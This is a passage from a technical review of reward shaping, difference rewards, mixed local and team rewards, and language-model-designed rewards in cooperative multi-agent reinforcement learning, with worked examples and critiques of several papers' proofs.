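In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) used mismatched discounts, 1 for the bonus and 0.95 for learning, in most of their experiments with a simulated factory. They judged the practical effect negligible. But their agents received only differences in potential, so there was no original reward to preserve. The potential counted finished tasks, collisions and other events, and its differences worked as an ordinary reward for those events.

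If the discounts match and the potential returns to zero at the end, such a reward gives every joint policy the same total. Ritz and colleagues imposed both conditions in one scenario, with independently trained agents. Under a fixed reward, the agents failed to finish within 50 steps, as one might expect if no policy is better than another. Agents whose reward changed partway through performed adequately. A difference in total reward under the final potential can't explain this. Perhaps the agents hadn't finished learning the values under that potential, or the program applied the conditions differently.

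Shaping can also change what the team learns if the potential isn't zero when an episode ends. Suppose the potential is 10 beside the animal and 0 after a catch, with no discounting. If time runs out while the hunters stand beside the animal and the program doesn't reset the potential, they keep the 10, which is more than the 8 they would get for a catch. Forbes and colleagues credit Grześ (2017) with the remedy of setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode, whatever state the team is in.

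When an episode stops at a time limit, the correct shaping bonus depends on whether the training target still includes an estimate of future rewards from the last state, $s'$. If it does, that estimate already contains $-\Phi(s')$, so the bonus must include $\gamma\Phi(s')$ to cancel it. If it doesn't, the bonus must treat the potential of $s'$ as zero.

### Potentials that change during training

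Ng and colleagues and Lu and colleagues assume a fixed potential. A designer may want to revise it as training goes on, for example when a model supplies the potential and improves with more data. One earlier view held that agents couldn't settle on a policy until the potential had stopped changing. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that the potential need not settle, provided that the bonus uses the potential of each state at the time of the visit:

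$$F(s,t,s',t')=\gamma\,\Phi(s',t')-\Phi(s,t).$$

When the team leaves a state, the shaping reward subtracts the same potential it added on arrival, even if the designer has since changed the potential function. These terms therefore still cancel, and the equilibria stay the same.

They tested this with potentials that never converge. In a maze, one agent received a new random potential between 0 and 50 at every step. It still learned the shortest route, which took 41 steps, though more slowly than without shaping. In the game of matching actions, with the safe option now worth 5, unshaped agents learned the best policy less than 10% of the time. Agents with random potentials learned it more often, even when the potentials favoured a mismatch, and they never settled on a mismatch.

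Random potentials contain no advice, so the improvement must have come from their effect on exploration. Without shaping, the agents explored only briefly, with $\varepsilon$ starting at 0.3 and shrinking by 1% per episode. A slower schedule might have helped just as much. The low success rate of the unshaped agents, compared with 72% in the earlier experiment, also suggests that the benefit of shaping depends heavily on the game and training settings.

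The theorem holds whether the potential is fixed or changes during training. With a fixed potential, the agents face a single shaped game whose values are always $Q-\Phi(s)$. A changing potential still shifts every policy's return by the same amount, but the values $Q-\Phi(s,t)$ change over time. Wiewiora's equivalence then fails, as Devlin and Kudenko also prove, because initial values can't include later changes in the potential. The derivation for VDN and QMIX fails for the same reason. Neither version of the theorem shows that a network can track these changing values.

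Bahrpeyma is stricter about potentials that depend on the learner's own estimates and warns against claiming that they preserve the original task's optimal policies. The bonuses still cancel in every run, as long as the program fixes a state's potential before the agents act there. But an agent that sees only the state has no fixed set of shaped values to learn, because the correct values also depend on how far training has progressed.

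VDN and QMIX learn from steps stored in memory, so potentials that change during training are easy to mishandle. Suppose a step leaves the team in the same state and there is no discounting, so the correct bonus is 0. If the program stored a departure potential of 2 and later recomputes only the arrival potential, which has risen to 10, the team receives a bonus of 8 instead. Storing the whole bonus avoids this mismatch, but the memory then mixes bonuses computed from old and new versions of the potential. This can make one of two equally good actions look better, as stored standardised rewards can.

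A program can avoid both problems by storing the states and recomputing both potentials whenever it draws a step from memory. The theorem for fixed potentials then applies to each batch, although the network has to adjust its values whenever the potential changes. Bahrpeyma describes this as solving a sequence of fixed shaping problems.

Forbes and colleagues extend potential-based shaping to bonuses that depend on everything an agent has done so far, such as rewards for visiting unfamiliar states. Their methods subtract every bonus, adjusted for discounting, by the end of the episode. This leaves the optimal policies unchanged as long as no bonus depends on the agent's later actions. They tested the methods on single agents in small grid worlds, where the corrected bonuses kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and in some cases sped up learning. Because the subtraction concerns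 only the total reward, it would also preserve the ranking of joint policies in a team with one shared reward. These methods could correct the kind of curiosity bonus used with Hu and colleagues' unconstrained version of QMIX.

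## Should each agent receive its own reward?

A shaping bonus added to the team reward still gives every agent the same reward, whatever each of them did. In a team of a hundred, one agent's action may barely affect that reward, which also rises and falls with its teammates' actions. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad, 2019) points out that exploration makes this worse, because teammates with poor policies lower the reward for an agent's good actions. Designers therefore often give each agent its own reward, but whether the team still pursues the original goal depends on how they calculate those rewards.

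### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

The difference reward measures how much one agent changed the result. The designer chooses a default action $c_i$ for agent $i$, such as standing still, and gives the agent

$$D_i(s,\mathbf u)=r(s,\mathbf u)-r\big(s,(c_i,\mathbf u_{-i})\big),$$

where $\mathbf u_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. An early version appears in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* under the name "Wonderful Life" utility, because it compares the world with one in which the agent had never existed.

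Suppose the partners' actions are fixed and agent $i$ switches from action $b$ to action $a$. The subtracted term doesn't contain the agent's own action, so it cancels:

$$D_i(a,\mathbf u_{-i})-D_i(b,\mathbf u_{-i})=r(a,\mathbf u_{-i})-r(b,\mathbf u_{-i}).$$

The agent therefore ranks its own actions exactly as it would under the team reward. Garrido-Merchán gives this proof for one-step games and concludes that the Nash equilibria stay the same. In the two-hunter game, these equilibria include the four in which nobody attacks.

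Difference rewards don't cure relative overgeneralisation either. The following calculation is a derivation from the definition and doesn't come from the papers on difference rewards. With Left as the default action, Hunter 1 receives these rewards:

| | Partner: Catch | Partner: Left | Partner: Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward for Catch | 8 | −12 | −12 | −5.33 |
| Team reward for Left | −12 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
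| Difference reward for Catch | 20 | −12 | −12 | −1.33 |
| Difference reward for Left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Catch earns 4/3 less than Left on average under both rewards. Changing the partner's attack rate changes this gap by the same amount under both, so the hunter still avoids Catch unless its partner attacks more than 3/8 of the time.

A difference reward can reduce noise, but with only two hunters it adds some. Suppose Hunter 1 estimates the gap between Catch and Left by playing one round of each, both against a random partner. The variance of the estimate is $88.9+32=120.9$ with the team reward and 227.6 with the difference reward. If ten other pairs hunt elsewhere at random and their results count in the team reward, the variance with the team reward rises to 1,148. With the difference reward it stays at 227.6, because the other pairs' results cancel in the subtraction. Hunter 1 then needs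 about a fifth as many rounds to measure the gap with the difference reward, but unfortunately this means it learns to avoid Catch faster.

What is subtracted also affects the noise. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes a version that subtracts the average result over the agent's own possible actions instead of the result of one default action. For the hunters, this leaves the gap at −4/3 and lowers the variance to 126.4, no matter how many other pairs are hunting.

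### When the subtraction changes the goal

The proof covers a single step. In a longer task, an agent's earlier actions affect which state the team is in, and therefore the amount subtracted later. Suppose an agent first chooses between two rooms. In room X the team earns 10 whatever the agent does there. In room Y the team earns 6 if the agent helps and 0 if the agent takes its default action. X is better for the team, but the agent's difference reward is $10-10=0$ in X and $6-0=6$ in Y, so the agent learns to choose Y and the team earns 6 instead of 10.

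*Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) reaches the same conclusion from Ng and colleagues' converse, which implies that difference rewards must change the equilibria of at least one task. The designer can avoid this by comparing whole episodes, subtracting the reward the team would have received if the agent had followed a default policy from the start. That amount doesn't depend on what the agent does, but calculating it requires simulating a second episode.

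Difference rewards also need not add up to the team reward. A joint catch gives each hunter 20, for a total of 40, although the team earned only 8. If a designer trained VDN on this total, the prize would be 40 and the penalty still 12, so the hunters would learn to attack even from random play. But training on the total can change the goal of another task. Suppose one worker alone produces 9, another alone produces 5, and both together produce 10. When both work, their difference rewards are 5 and 1. These add up to 6, which is less than the 9 from the first worker alone, so a team trained on the total would leave the second worker idle.

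The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, divides the team reward into shares that add up to the whole. Each agent's share is the amount it adds when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with three agents who together produce 14. Their Shapley values are 5.67, 5.67 and 2.67, while their difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15. For a team of $n$ agents, each Shapley value requires calculating what the agent adds to each of the $2^{n-1}$ possible groups of teammates, so practical methods estimate it from samples.

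Fair shares make the hunters' problem harder. With Left as the default, a joint catch gives each hunter 4, a lone attacker bears the full −12, and a hunter who hangs back gets 0. If the partner attacks with probability $q$, Catch is now better only if

$$4q>12(1-q),$$

which means that the partner must attack more than three times in four. A hunter who hangs back no longer shares the penalty for its partner's lone attack, so it has less reason to join in.

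### Difference rewards in practice

Devlin and colleagues tested these rewards in a simulation of a crowded beach. A hundred agents choose among five sections, and each section adds $xe^{-x/7}$ to the total, where $x$ is the number of agents on it. A section adds the most when it has seven agents. The highest total, about 10.3, comes from putting seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth. An even spread gives only 5.7.

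An agent that receives the value of its own section has a strong reason to deviate from this plan. It earns almost nothing in the crowded section and would earn 2.55 by joining a section of seven, but the total would fall by about 0.02. A difference reward would favour staying, because the agent would receive about −0.02 for joining the smaller section and almost exactly 0 for staying. In the one-step version of the task, agents with the team reward did significantly better than agents with local rewards, and agents with difference rewards did better still.

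Devlin and colleagues also combined difference rewards with potential-based shaping, and they call the combination DRiP. On the one-step beach, DRiP converged 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone. However, the potential used there helped the agents a great deal, because it specified which section each should go to and deliberately overcrowded one of them. A potential that encouraged slight overcrowding everywhere made the final result worse, but DRiP with that potential still matched the team reward combined with the best of four potentials.

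The other combination, CaP, keeps the team reward and uses the team's performance without a given agent as that agent's potential. The designer can define this potential without domain knowledge. Because CaP is a form of potential-based shaping, it preserves the equilibria of the team reward. It did better than the team reward alone on both the beach task and a grid task. DRiP did better than CaP, but it preserves only the equilibria of the difference rewards, which may differ from those of the team reward.

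In the grid task, four agents spread out to observe four points of interest, and only the best observation of each point counts. Local rewards did as well as difference rewards on a 10 × 10 grid and significantly better on a 100 × 100 grid where actions sometimes failed. The agents rarely got in each other's way, so rewarding each for its own observations did little harm and gave it a clear signal. On the larger grid, adding a potential that drove the agents away from the centre improved the result of difference rewards by 196%, so the lower noise of difference rewards apparently wasn't enough when the agents also had to explore a large space.

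All these agents learned independently, so the results don't show what difference rewards would do for VDN or QMIX, which train on one team reward. The method also requires knowing what the reward would have been if the agent had acted differently. A designer who wrote the reward function can calculate this. Otherwise, a network can learn to predict it, as in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2021).

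### When local rewards add up

A local reward depends only on an agent's own part of the task. If the team reward in a one-step game is a sum of local rewards, each depending on one agent's action, VDN can represent it exactly. Longer tasks need another condition. Let $s_i$ be the part of the state that concerns agent $i$, and suppose that

$$r(s,\mathbf u)=\sum_i r_i(s_i,u_i)$$

and that the probabilities of agent $i$'s next local state depend only on $s_i$ and $u_i$. At the last step the joint action value is a sum with one term per agent. Each term contains a different agent's action, so the maximum of the sum equals the sum of the maxima. The value one step earlier is therefore also a sum, and so on back to the start. If each agent can see its own $s_i$, VDN can represent the optimal joint action value exactly.

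The condition on the next state matters. Suppose the two hunters' rewards arrive one step after they act. Each hunter then gets 4 after a joint catch, −6 after a lone attack and 0 otherwise, regardless of its action at the second step. Every team reward is now a sum of local rewards. But without discounting, the joint action values at the first step are still 8, −12 and 0, so VDN fails as before. Splitting the 8 into two 4s doesn't help, because each hunter's 4 still depends on what its partner did at the first step.

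When both conditions hold, the agents have separate tasks whose rewards are added together. Each agent could learn alone from its local reward, without noise from the other agents. VDN's guarantee is therefore strongest when the agents don't need to coordinate.

### When separate rewards create a different game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player rewarded only with its own payoff does better by defecting whatever the partner does, so both defect and their total is 2.

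If each player instead receives the sum of both payoffs, each gets 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one defects and 2 when both defect. Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does. These payoffs can't be written exactly as a sum of one score per player, but VDN still chooses cooperation under random play, because cooperating averages 5.5 and defecting averages 3.5.

Replacing the team reward with local rewards can turn an easy team task into a dilemma. According to *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), problems with individual rewards are considerably harder to solve because the agents' interests may conflict.

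Many designers compromise by giving each agent its local reward plus $\alpha$ times the team reward. The right weight depends on the task. In the prisoner's dilemma with $\alpha=1$, a player whose partner cooperates gets $3+6=9$ for cooperating and $5+5=10$ for defecting. If the partner defects, cooperating gives 5 and defecting gives 3. So in every equilibrium where the players don't randomise, one defects and the other cooperates, for a team reward of 5. For cooperation to be the better choice whatever the partner does, $\alpha$ must be above 2.

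Traffic creates a milder conflict. Suppose drivers choose between a road that always takes an hour and one that takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of them uses it. Drivers who minimise their own travel time all take the second road, so the average trip takes one hour. Garrido-Merchán uses this well-known example from Pigou to show that a planner would send half the drivers each way, for an average of 45 minutes. Difference rewards would produce the same split, because they penalise each driver for the total travel time it adds. A driver on the first road adds one hour. A driver on the second adds $x$ hours for its own trip and another $x$ by slowing the others down, and this total of $2x$ equals one hour when half the drivers are there.

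### Local, team and mixed rewards compared

Mao, Gong and Xiao (2020), in *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing*, compared such rewards for agents that direct internet traffic. The goal is to keep the busiest link in the network as lightly loaded as possible, so the team reward is 1 minus that link's load. One local reward considers only the links attached to the agent's router, and another considers every link that the router's traffic can reach. Mao and colleagues ran each version ten times on three networks. These are the numbers of runs that converged:

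| Reward | Simple network | Moderate network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team only | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Local, attached links | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Local, reachable links | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Team + attached links | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Team + reachable links | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| Team + attached links, local part fading | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Team + reachable links, local part fading | 9 | 9 | 5 |

With ten runs per cell, small differences mean little, but the rise from three to nine on the moderate network is unlikely to be due to chance. On the simple network, most failures with the attached-links reward involved two links further away, whose load wasn't part of any agent's reward.

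More reliable convergence didn't always mean better routes. On the moderate network, the busiest link averaged a load of 0.62 with the reachable-links reward alone, 0.68 when the team reward was added and 0.73 with the team reward alone. Mao and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary and recommend the fixed mixture because the fading one was sensitive to its settings, partly because the replay memory contained rewards calculated with old weights. But only the fading mixture moves the training objective back towards the team reward.

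Mixing individual rewards with the team reward throughout training can lower final performance. In football experiments, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave the team a reward of 1 for a goal and gave individual players rewards for good positions, shots, passes and keeping the ball. Players trained only on individual rewards scored far more goals early on than those trained only on goals, but their scoring fell after about 15 million steps as they found better ways to earn individual rewards. Players trained on the sum of the two rewards also improved quickly at first, but their final score was lower than that of players trained only on goals, who needed almost the full 50 million steps to reach their best level.

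Wang and colleagues' own method, IRAT, keeps the rewards separate by training two policies for each agent, one on its individual reward and the other on the team reward. The individual policy chooses the actions during training, and the team policy learns from the resulting data. Training first pulls the team policy towards the individual one, and later pulls the individual policy towards the team one. After training, the agent uses only the team policy. IRAT reached six goals per game within 5 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million. By the end of training, it scored as many goals per game as the players trained only on goals.

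IRAT also worked when individual rewards conflicted with the team's goal. In one task, three agents had to meet on a landmark smaller than any of them, which made collisions unavoidable, but their individual rewards discouraged collisions. Agents trained on individual rewards alone became less likely to succeed as they learned to avoid each other. Agents trained with IRAT accepted collisions and earned a much higher team reward than those trained with the other methods. These experiments used policy-gradient learners, so they test the rewards and not value decomposition.

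Individual rewards can also produce idle agents, which they are often meant to prevent. In a pursuit game in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), making the pursuers slower led to teams in which only one pursuer ever earned a reward for a capture. Without rewards to reinforce what they had learned, the others gradually lost the ability to catch anything.

Sometimes the choice makes little difference. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) compared team and individual rewards in the video game Space Invaders and found no large effect, either for independent learners or for algorithms with centralised training. It ran each algorithm once with each reward, so it could have detected only a large effect.

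### Teams of language models

Mixed rewards now also train teams of language models. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), Zhao, Hu and colleagues gave each model a role, such as writing a program or writing tests for it. Each agent receives

$$r_i=\alpha\,r^{\text{team}}+r_i^{\text{local}},$$

with $\alpha=1$ and no tuning. For programming, the team reward is the share of a fixed set of tests that the program passes. The tester's local reward depends mainly on whether a known correct program passes the tests it wrote.

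At each turn, the training program samples four answers from an agent to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All four share the same history, so subtracting their average score works much like subtracting the average over an agent's own actions in a difference reward. It also cancels any part of the team reward that is equal for all four answers. In the published procedure, the program scores each answer immediately after sampling it, so a test that would help the programmer only in the next round earns nothing extra from the team reward when it is scored.

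Zhao and colleagues found that a small model working alone solved 5% of the problems in a path-planning task. Two agents trained separately and then combined solved 16%, and two trained together solved 96%. When the jointly trained agents swapped roles, they solved only 6%, so each had specialised in its own role.

The ablation concerns how detailed the rewards are. The full version includes hints, such as whether a move lies on a shortest path. The simpler version gives the team 1 for success and gives each agent a local reward only for a correctly formatted answer. These are the success rates with a larger model:

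| Task | Detailed rewards | Success and format only |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| Sudoku | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Path planning | 93.0% | 89.0% |

The hints therefore account for little of the final success. But both versions use the same $\alpha$ and include a local reward, so the ablation doesn't show whether mixing the rewards helps or what $\alpha$ should be. The weight hardly matters for the programmer, since 80% of its local reward is the same test score as the team reward. It would matter more in a task where an agent could raise its local reward by lowering the team reward, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where $\alpha=1$ is too low.

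## Can a learned or machine-written reward keep the team's goal?

People wrote the hints and chose the weights in nearly all the experiments so far. A designer can now have a language model do this, or train a network to produce rewards from the team's results. Such a reward may contain mistakes that nobody notices, so the original goal needs protection. One safeguard restricts the reward to a form that can't change the best joint policy, usually a potential. The other allows any form but keeps only the candidate whose team does best under the original reward.

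### Choosing among programs that a language model wrote

Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, used the second safeguard in Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. The original team reward is 20 for each soup delivered. A language model reads a description of the task and of the data that the simulator can report, then writes a program that gives each agent its own bonus at every step. Agent $i$ trains on

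$$\tilde r_i=r+\lambda\,b_i,$$

where $r$ is the original reward, $b_i$ the bonus and $\lambda$ a fixed weight.

A filter rejects programs that crash or behave randomly, and it limits the size of the bonuses. It doesn't check whether a bonus changes the best joint policy. Urgun and Gungor trained a new MAPPO team on each of four programs and compared the teams on the original reward alone. The language model then saw the results and wrote four more programs. It also saw how evenly each program divided the bonuses and how strongly the agents' actions depended on each other, but these measures had no say in which program won. The average original reward per episode rose in all four kitchens:

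| Kitchen | Original reward only | Selected from first four | Selected from second four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The paper reports a nearly 12-fold rise in deliveries in Coordination Ring, from 0.15 to 7.65, but those figures give a 51-fold rise. The 0.15 is probably a misprint for 0.65, because a score of 13 at 20 points per soup equals 0.65 deliveries, which fits a 12-fold rise.

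Picking the program with the highest noisy score makes it look better than it is. If eight programs were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 20 between training runs, the best score would on average be about 28 points too high. Urgun and Gungor report the variation between test episodes but not between training runs, so the size of this effect is unknown. It could account for part of the 40-point gain in Cramped Room, but hardly for the 140-point gain in Coordination Ring. Training the winning program again with new random seeds would show how much of each gain remains.

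Being able to write any bonus could help the two hunters. Suppose a program adds $b$ to the team reward for each hunter who chooses Catch. VDN can represent this bonus exactly, so its score for Catch rises by $b$. Under random play, Catch scores 4/3 below Left without the bonus, so the hunters still stay away with $b=1$ but attack together with $b=2$. On the original reward, the team trained with $b=1$ earns 0 and the team trained with $b=2$ earns 8, so selection keeps the program with $b=2$. A potential on states could not have produced this change.

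However, selection can only compare the programs it has. Urgun and Gungor prove nothing about the best joint policy, and a program whose bonus keeps the team away from that policy can still be selected if the other seven are worse. Their published algorithm also leaves the unshaped reward out of the comparison, so it could in principle return a program that is worse than using none.

### Letting a model supply only the potential

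Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MARS-RA*, used the first safeguard for simulated robots that see only their own camera images. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model that handles both text and images, looks at the images from two robots and judges which one is contributing more to the team. It answers for each pair in both orders, because such models tend to favour one position. The program then gives each robot a score $c_i$ that best explains all the answers, assuming that robot $i$ beats robot $j$ with probability $e^{c_i}/(e^{c_i}+e^{c_j})$. The robot's potential is its share of the total,

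$$\psi_i=\frac{e^{c_i}}{\sum_j e^{c_j}},$$

and its bonus is $\rho\,(\gamma\psi_i'-\psi_i)$, where $\psi_i'$ is its potential at the next step and $\rho$ a fixed weight.

The robots learned with MAPPO. The original reward was +1 for completing the task and −1 for a collision or for running out of time. Without the bonus, two robots passed through a gate in 2% of attempts, three herded sheep in 6% and four collected balls in 3%. With it, the rates were 52%, 68% and 46%. The bonus can't inflate these rates, because the original reward determines what counts as success. When the model scored every robot directly instead of comparing pairs, training was less stable and the results were worse overall, although those scores were also added through a potential. Wang and colleagues also trained two robots in a scanned copy of a real room, and the real robots then passed the gate in 16 of 25 trials.

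Wang and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the scores approach the model's own stable preferences, whether or not those preferences are right. Gemini's judgements agreed with a detailed hand-written reward about 70% of the time. To claim that the bonus preserves the goal, Wang and colleagues rely instead on Devlin and Kudenko's theorem about changing potentials. As defined, the bonus meets the theorem's main conditions because it uses the potential at the time of each visit, the same discount as the learner, and a potential of zero at the end of the episode.

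The formula defines a potential only for robots that are present, but robots leave the room when their batteries run out and return later. If the program only pauses the bonuses during an absence, a robot's potentials on leaving and returning don't cancel, so it would gain by leaving with a high potential and returning with a low one. Counting an absent robot's potential as zero, and applying the bonus when it leaves and when it returns, would restore the cancellation.

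The method also depends on giving each robot its own reward. The shares of the robots present always add up to 1, so with $\gamma=0.99$ and no robots joining or leaving, their bonuses add up to $-0.01\rho$ on every step before the last, whatever the robots do. Adding these bonuses to the single team reward that VDN and QMIX use would therefore give no information about which robots were helping.

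### Football with instructions

*Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives its potential from pictures of a simulated football match. The potential is how well a drawing of the pitch matches an instruction such as "the blue team is passing", as scored by CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Every 50 rounds of training, a second model takes a replay as input and selects the next instruction from a fixed list. The players learn with MAPPO, and the original reward is given only for goals.

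In eleven-against-eleven matches, this method had a higher final win rate than MAPPO and two other learners without shaping. It also beat MAPPO shaped with a hand-made potential based on the ball's position. The advantage was larger against the harder opponent.

The proof that the method preserves the optimal policy assumes one fixed instruction and a potential of zero at the end of the episode. In training the instruction changes. If it changes only between episodes, the bonuses within each episode still cancel and the conclusion holds. But the published pseudocode puts the change inside the loop over time steps and uses one instruction for both halves of each bonus. A change at step $t$ would then leave

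$$\gamma^t\big(\phi_{\text{old}}(s_t)-\phi_{\text{new}}(s_t)\big),$$

which rewards the team for being in a state that suits the old instruction better than the new one. With five changes in about 28 million steps, as the text describes, this would hardly matter.

The theorem also doesn't determine how the trained team will play. Doubling the bonus's weight from 0.5 to 1 lowered the win rate, although the weight can't change which policy is best. Teams trained with a single fixed instruction also kept the corresponding style, and the one told to attack took many shots. Either these teams hadn't reached a best policy, or several styles were equally good. Ma and colleagues want the players to follow human common sense as well as win. A potential can steer the search towards sensible-looking play, but it can't make such play the best policy if an odd tactic scores more goals.

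### Changing the potential while QMIX learns

A changing potential is harder to handle in QMIX because QMIX reuses experience from earlier play. Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They used Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, to turn an instruction such as "avoid collisions" into five weights between 0 and 5. The potential is the sum of five hand-made features, each multiplied by its weight. In one task, the features include distance to the targets, collisions and speed.

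The first of three tasks, Simple Spread, asks three agents to cover three landmarks. In the second, a foraging game, several agents must lift a piece of food at the same time, and an episode counts as a success if they collect at least one piece. The third is a StarCraft-style battle between two teams of three. Keddouri and colleagues compared QMIX without shaping to three versions with it. One asked the model for new weights before every episode, another froze the weights for long phases, and the last smoothed them. These are the success rates over five runs:

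| | Simple Spread | Foraging | Battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 74.4% | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| New weights every episode | 15.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| Weights frozen in phases | 84.1% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| Smoothed weights | 86.7% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

Keddouri and colleagues hypothesise that the effect of shaping depends on how well the team does without it. Any shaping helps a team that almost never succeeds. If the team is already fairly good, steady shaping helps but unsteady shaping ruins its performance. A nearly perfect team has little to gain. They don't treat this as established, because they have only one task of each kind and the tasks differ in many other ways. A task that is hopeless for QMIX may also be manageable for another learner, since VDN succeeded in 49.6% of the foraging episodes without shaping.

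The experiments don't isolate the language model's contribution either. Keddouri and colleagues point out that hand-chosen fixed weights might have solved the foraging task just as well, since people designed the features, but they didn't test this.

They attribute the collapse in Simple Spread to changing weights, which they say stop the bonuses from cancelling and fill the replay memory with outdated rewards. But in this experiment the bonuses still cancelled within each episode, because the weights changed only between episodes. The memory, which holds 5,000 episodes, did contain outdated bonuses. However, the potential is a weighted sum, so averaging many outdated bonuses gives the bonus for the average weights, which is also potential-based. The mixture favours an action only if the agents took it more often under some weights than under others. Otherwise it just adds noise, and the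 bonuses were only about 5% as large as the original reward.

Two of the results also suggest that outdated rewards are not the whole cause. The smoothed version moves the weights one fifth of the way to the model's latest answer in each episode, so over 99% of a revision has taken effect after 21 episodes. Smoothing therefore mainly removes the jitter between episodes, and a memory of 5,000 episodes is nearly as out of date as it would be without it. VDN, with the same kind of memory and new weights every episode, reached 75.2% in Simple Spread, compared with 80.0% without shaping, a difference of less than half the standard deviation between runs.

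More smoothing wasn't reliably better. In single test runs, the final success rate was 42% when the weights moved by 10% per episode, 86% when they moved by 20%, and 57.5% when they moved by 30%. Keddouri and colleagues chose 20% on this basis, but warn that one run can't establish how sensitive training is to the setting.

In a further test, they took a trained Simple Spread team that succeeded 80% of the time, set the potential's weights according to a new instruction and trained the team for another 5,000 episodes. Success fell to between 0% and 0.5% for all three instructions. They see this as more evidence that changing the reward destabilises QMIX, but the potential was fixed throughout the extra training. They report no run in which the team continued training with its old weights, which would have shown whether the new potential or the restart caused the drop.

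If outdated bonuses cause the collapse, recomputing the stored bonuses from the current weights should eliminate it. None of the versions included this direct test.

It is also unclear whether the steady versions preserved the goal. Keddouri and colleagues don't say whether the potential returns to zero when an episode ends. Simple Spread lasts 25 steps, so with a discount of 0.99, a potential that isn't reset would add 0.78 times its final value to the return. The team would get extra reward for finishing near the landmarks. This could raise the success rate by changing the goal, and the main comparison doesn't report returns under the original reward.

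### Learning a reward from rankings

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) replaces the original reward during policy training with one learned by a network. In its task, agents on a crowded grid repeatedly travel to new destinations. Each agent has its own reward, so this isn't strictly a team task. An agent earns 0.01 whenever it steps onto a waypoint along its planned path, but receives the accumulated reward only every 20 steps. The network takes one agent's surroundings as input and assigns a reward to each of the agent's five possible actions.

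To train the network, the program compares pairs of 16-step segments, $A$ and $B$. If $B$ earned more of the original reward, training raises

$$P(B\text{ is better})=\frac{e^{\hat R(B)}}{e^{\hat R(A)}+e^{\hat R(B)}},$$

where $\hat R$ is the discounted sum of the learned rewards. (The paper prints the segments the other way round, which would teach the network to prefer the worse one and is presumably a slip.) There is no pool of candidates. The program alternates between training this network and training the agents, with either MAPPO or a version in which each agent learns separately.

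The theorem behind ARMS states that if the learned reward ranks all possible trajectories in the same order as the original, each agent's best responses, and therefore the Nash equilibria, stay the same. The theorem assumes that neither the environment nor the other agents behave randomly, and the result fails without that assumption. For example, dividing the two hunters' penalty by ten keeps the three outcomes in the same order but changes the best response to a random partner from staying away to attacking.

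ARMS doesn't meet the theorem's conditions in practice. The agents choose actions at random with learned probabilities, and the network learns an approximate ranking of short segments. When rewards arrive only every 30 steps, nearly half the segments contain no reward. The theorem can therefore only motivate the design, which is how Abboud and Gal present it.

With 16 agents learning separately, ARMS raised the total original reward to 2,156, compared with 1,307 for a hand-made potential and 1,213 without shaping. But at the exploration setting used in that experiment, the 16 agents together reached only about one destination every two episodes. They had learned to step back and forth, which earns the waypoint reward on every second move. With much more exploration, they reached about eight destinations per episode. Abboud and Gal report arrivals only for ARMS, so their figures don't show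 whether agents reach their destinations more often with ARMS than with the alternatives.

In this case the agents trained on the learned reward earned more of the original reward, and the original reward was at fault. Selecting candidates by the original reward would have kept the agents that stepped back and forth.

### Dividing the result of an episode

A different way to learn a reward is to take the result of a whole episode and divide it among the steps and agents that produced it. Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give agent $i$ at step $t$ the reward

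$$r_{i,t}=w'_{i,t}\,w_t\,R(\tau),$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the return of episode $\tau$. The weights $w_t$ add up to 1 over the episode, and at each step the weights $w'_{i,t}$ add up to 1 over the agents. A network learns the division by predicting the return as a sum of individual contributions. Many different divisions give the right sum, so an accurate prediction doesn't prove that the credit went to the right agent.

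Kapoor and colleagues say that this is a form of potential-based shaping and therefore preserves the optimal policy. Their proof sets the discount to 1 and uses the potential

$$\Phi_i(s_t)=R(\tau)\sum_{t'\le t}w'_{i,t'}\,w_{t'}.$$

This depends on the result of the whole episode, which nobody knows at step $t$. Two episodes that pass through the same state can have different results, so this isn't a function of the state. At the end of the episode, it equals the agent's full share of the return instead of zero, so the bonuses don't cancel.

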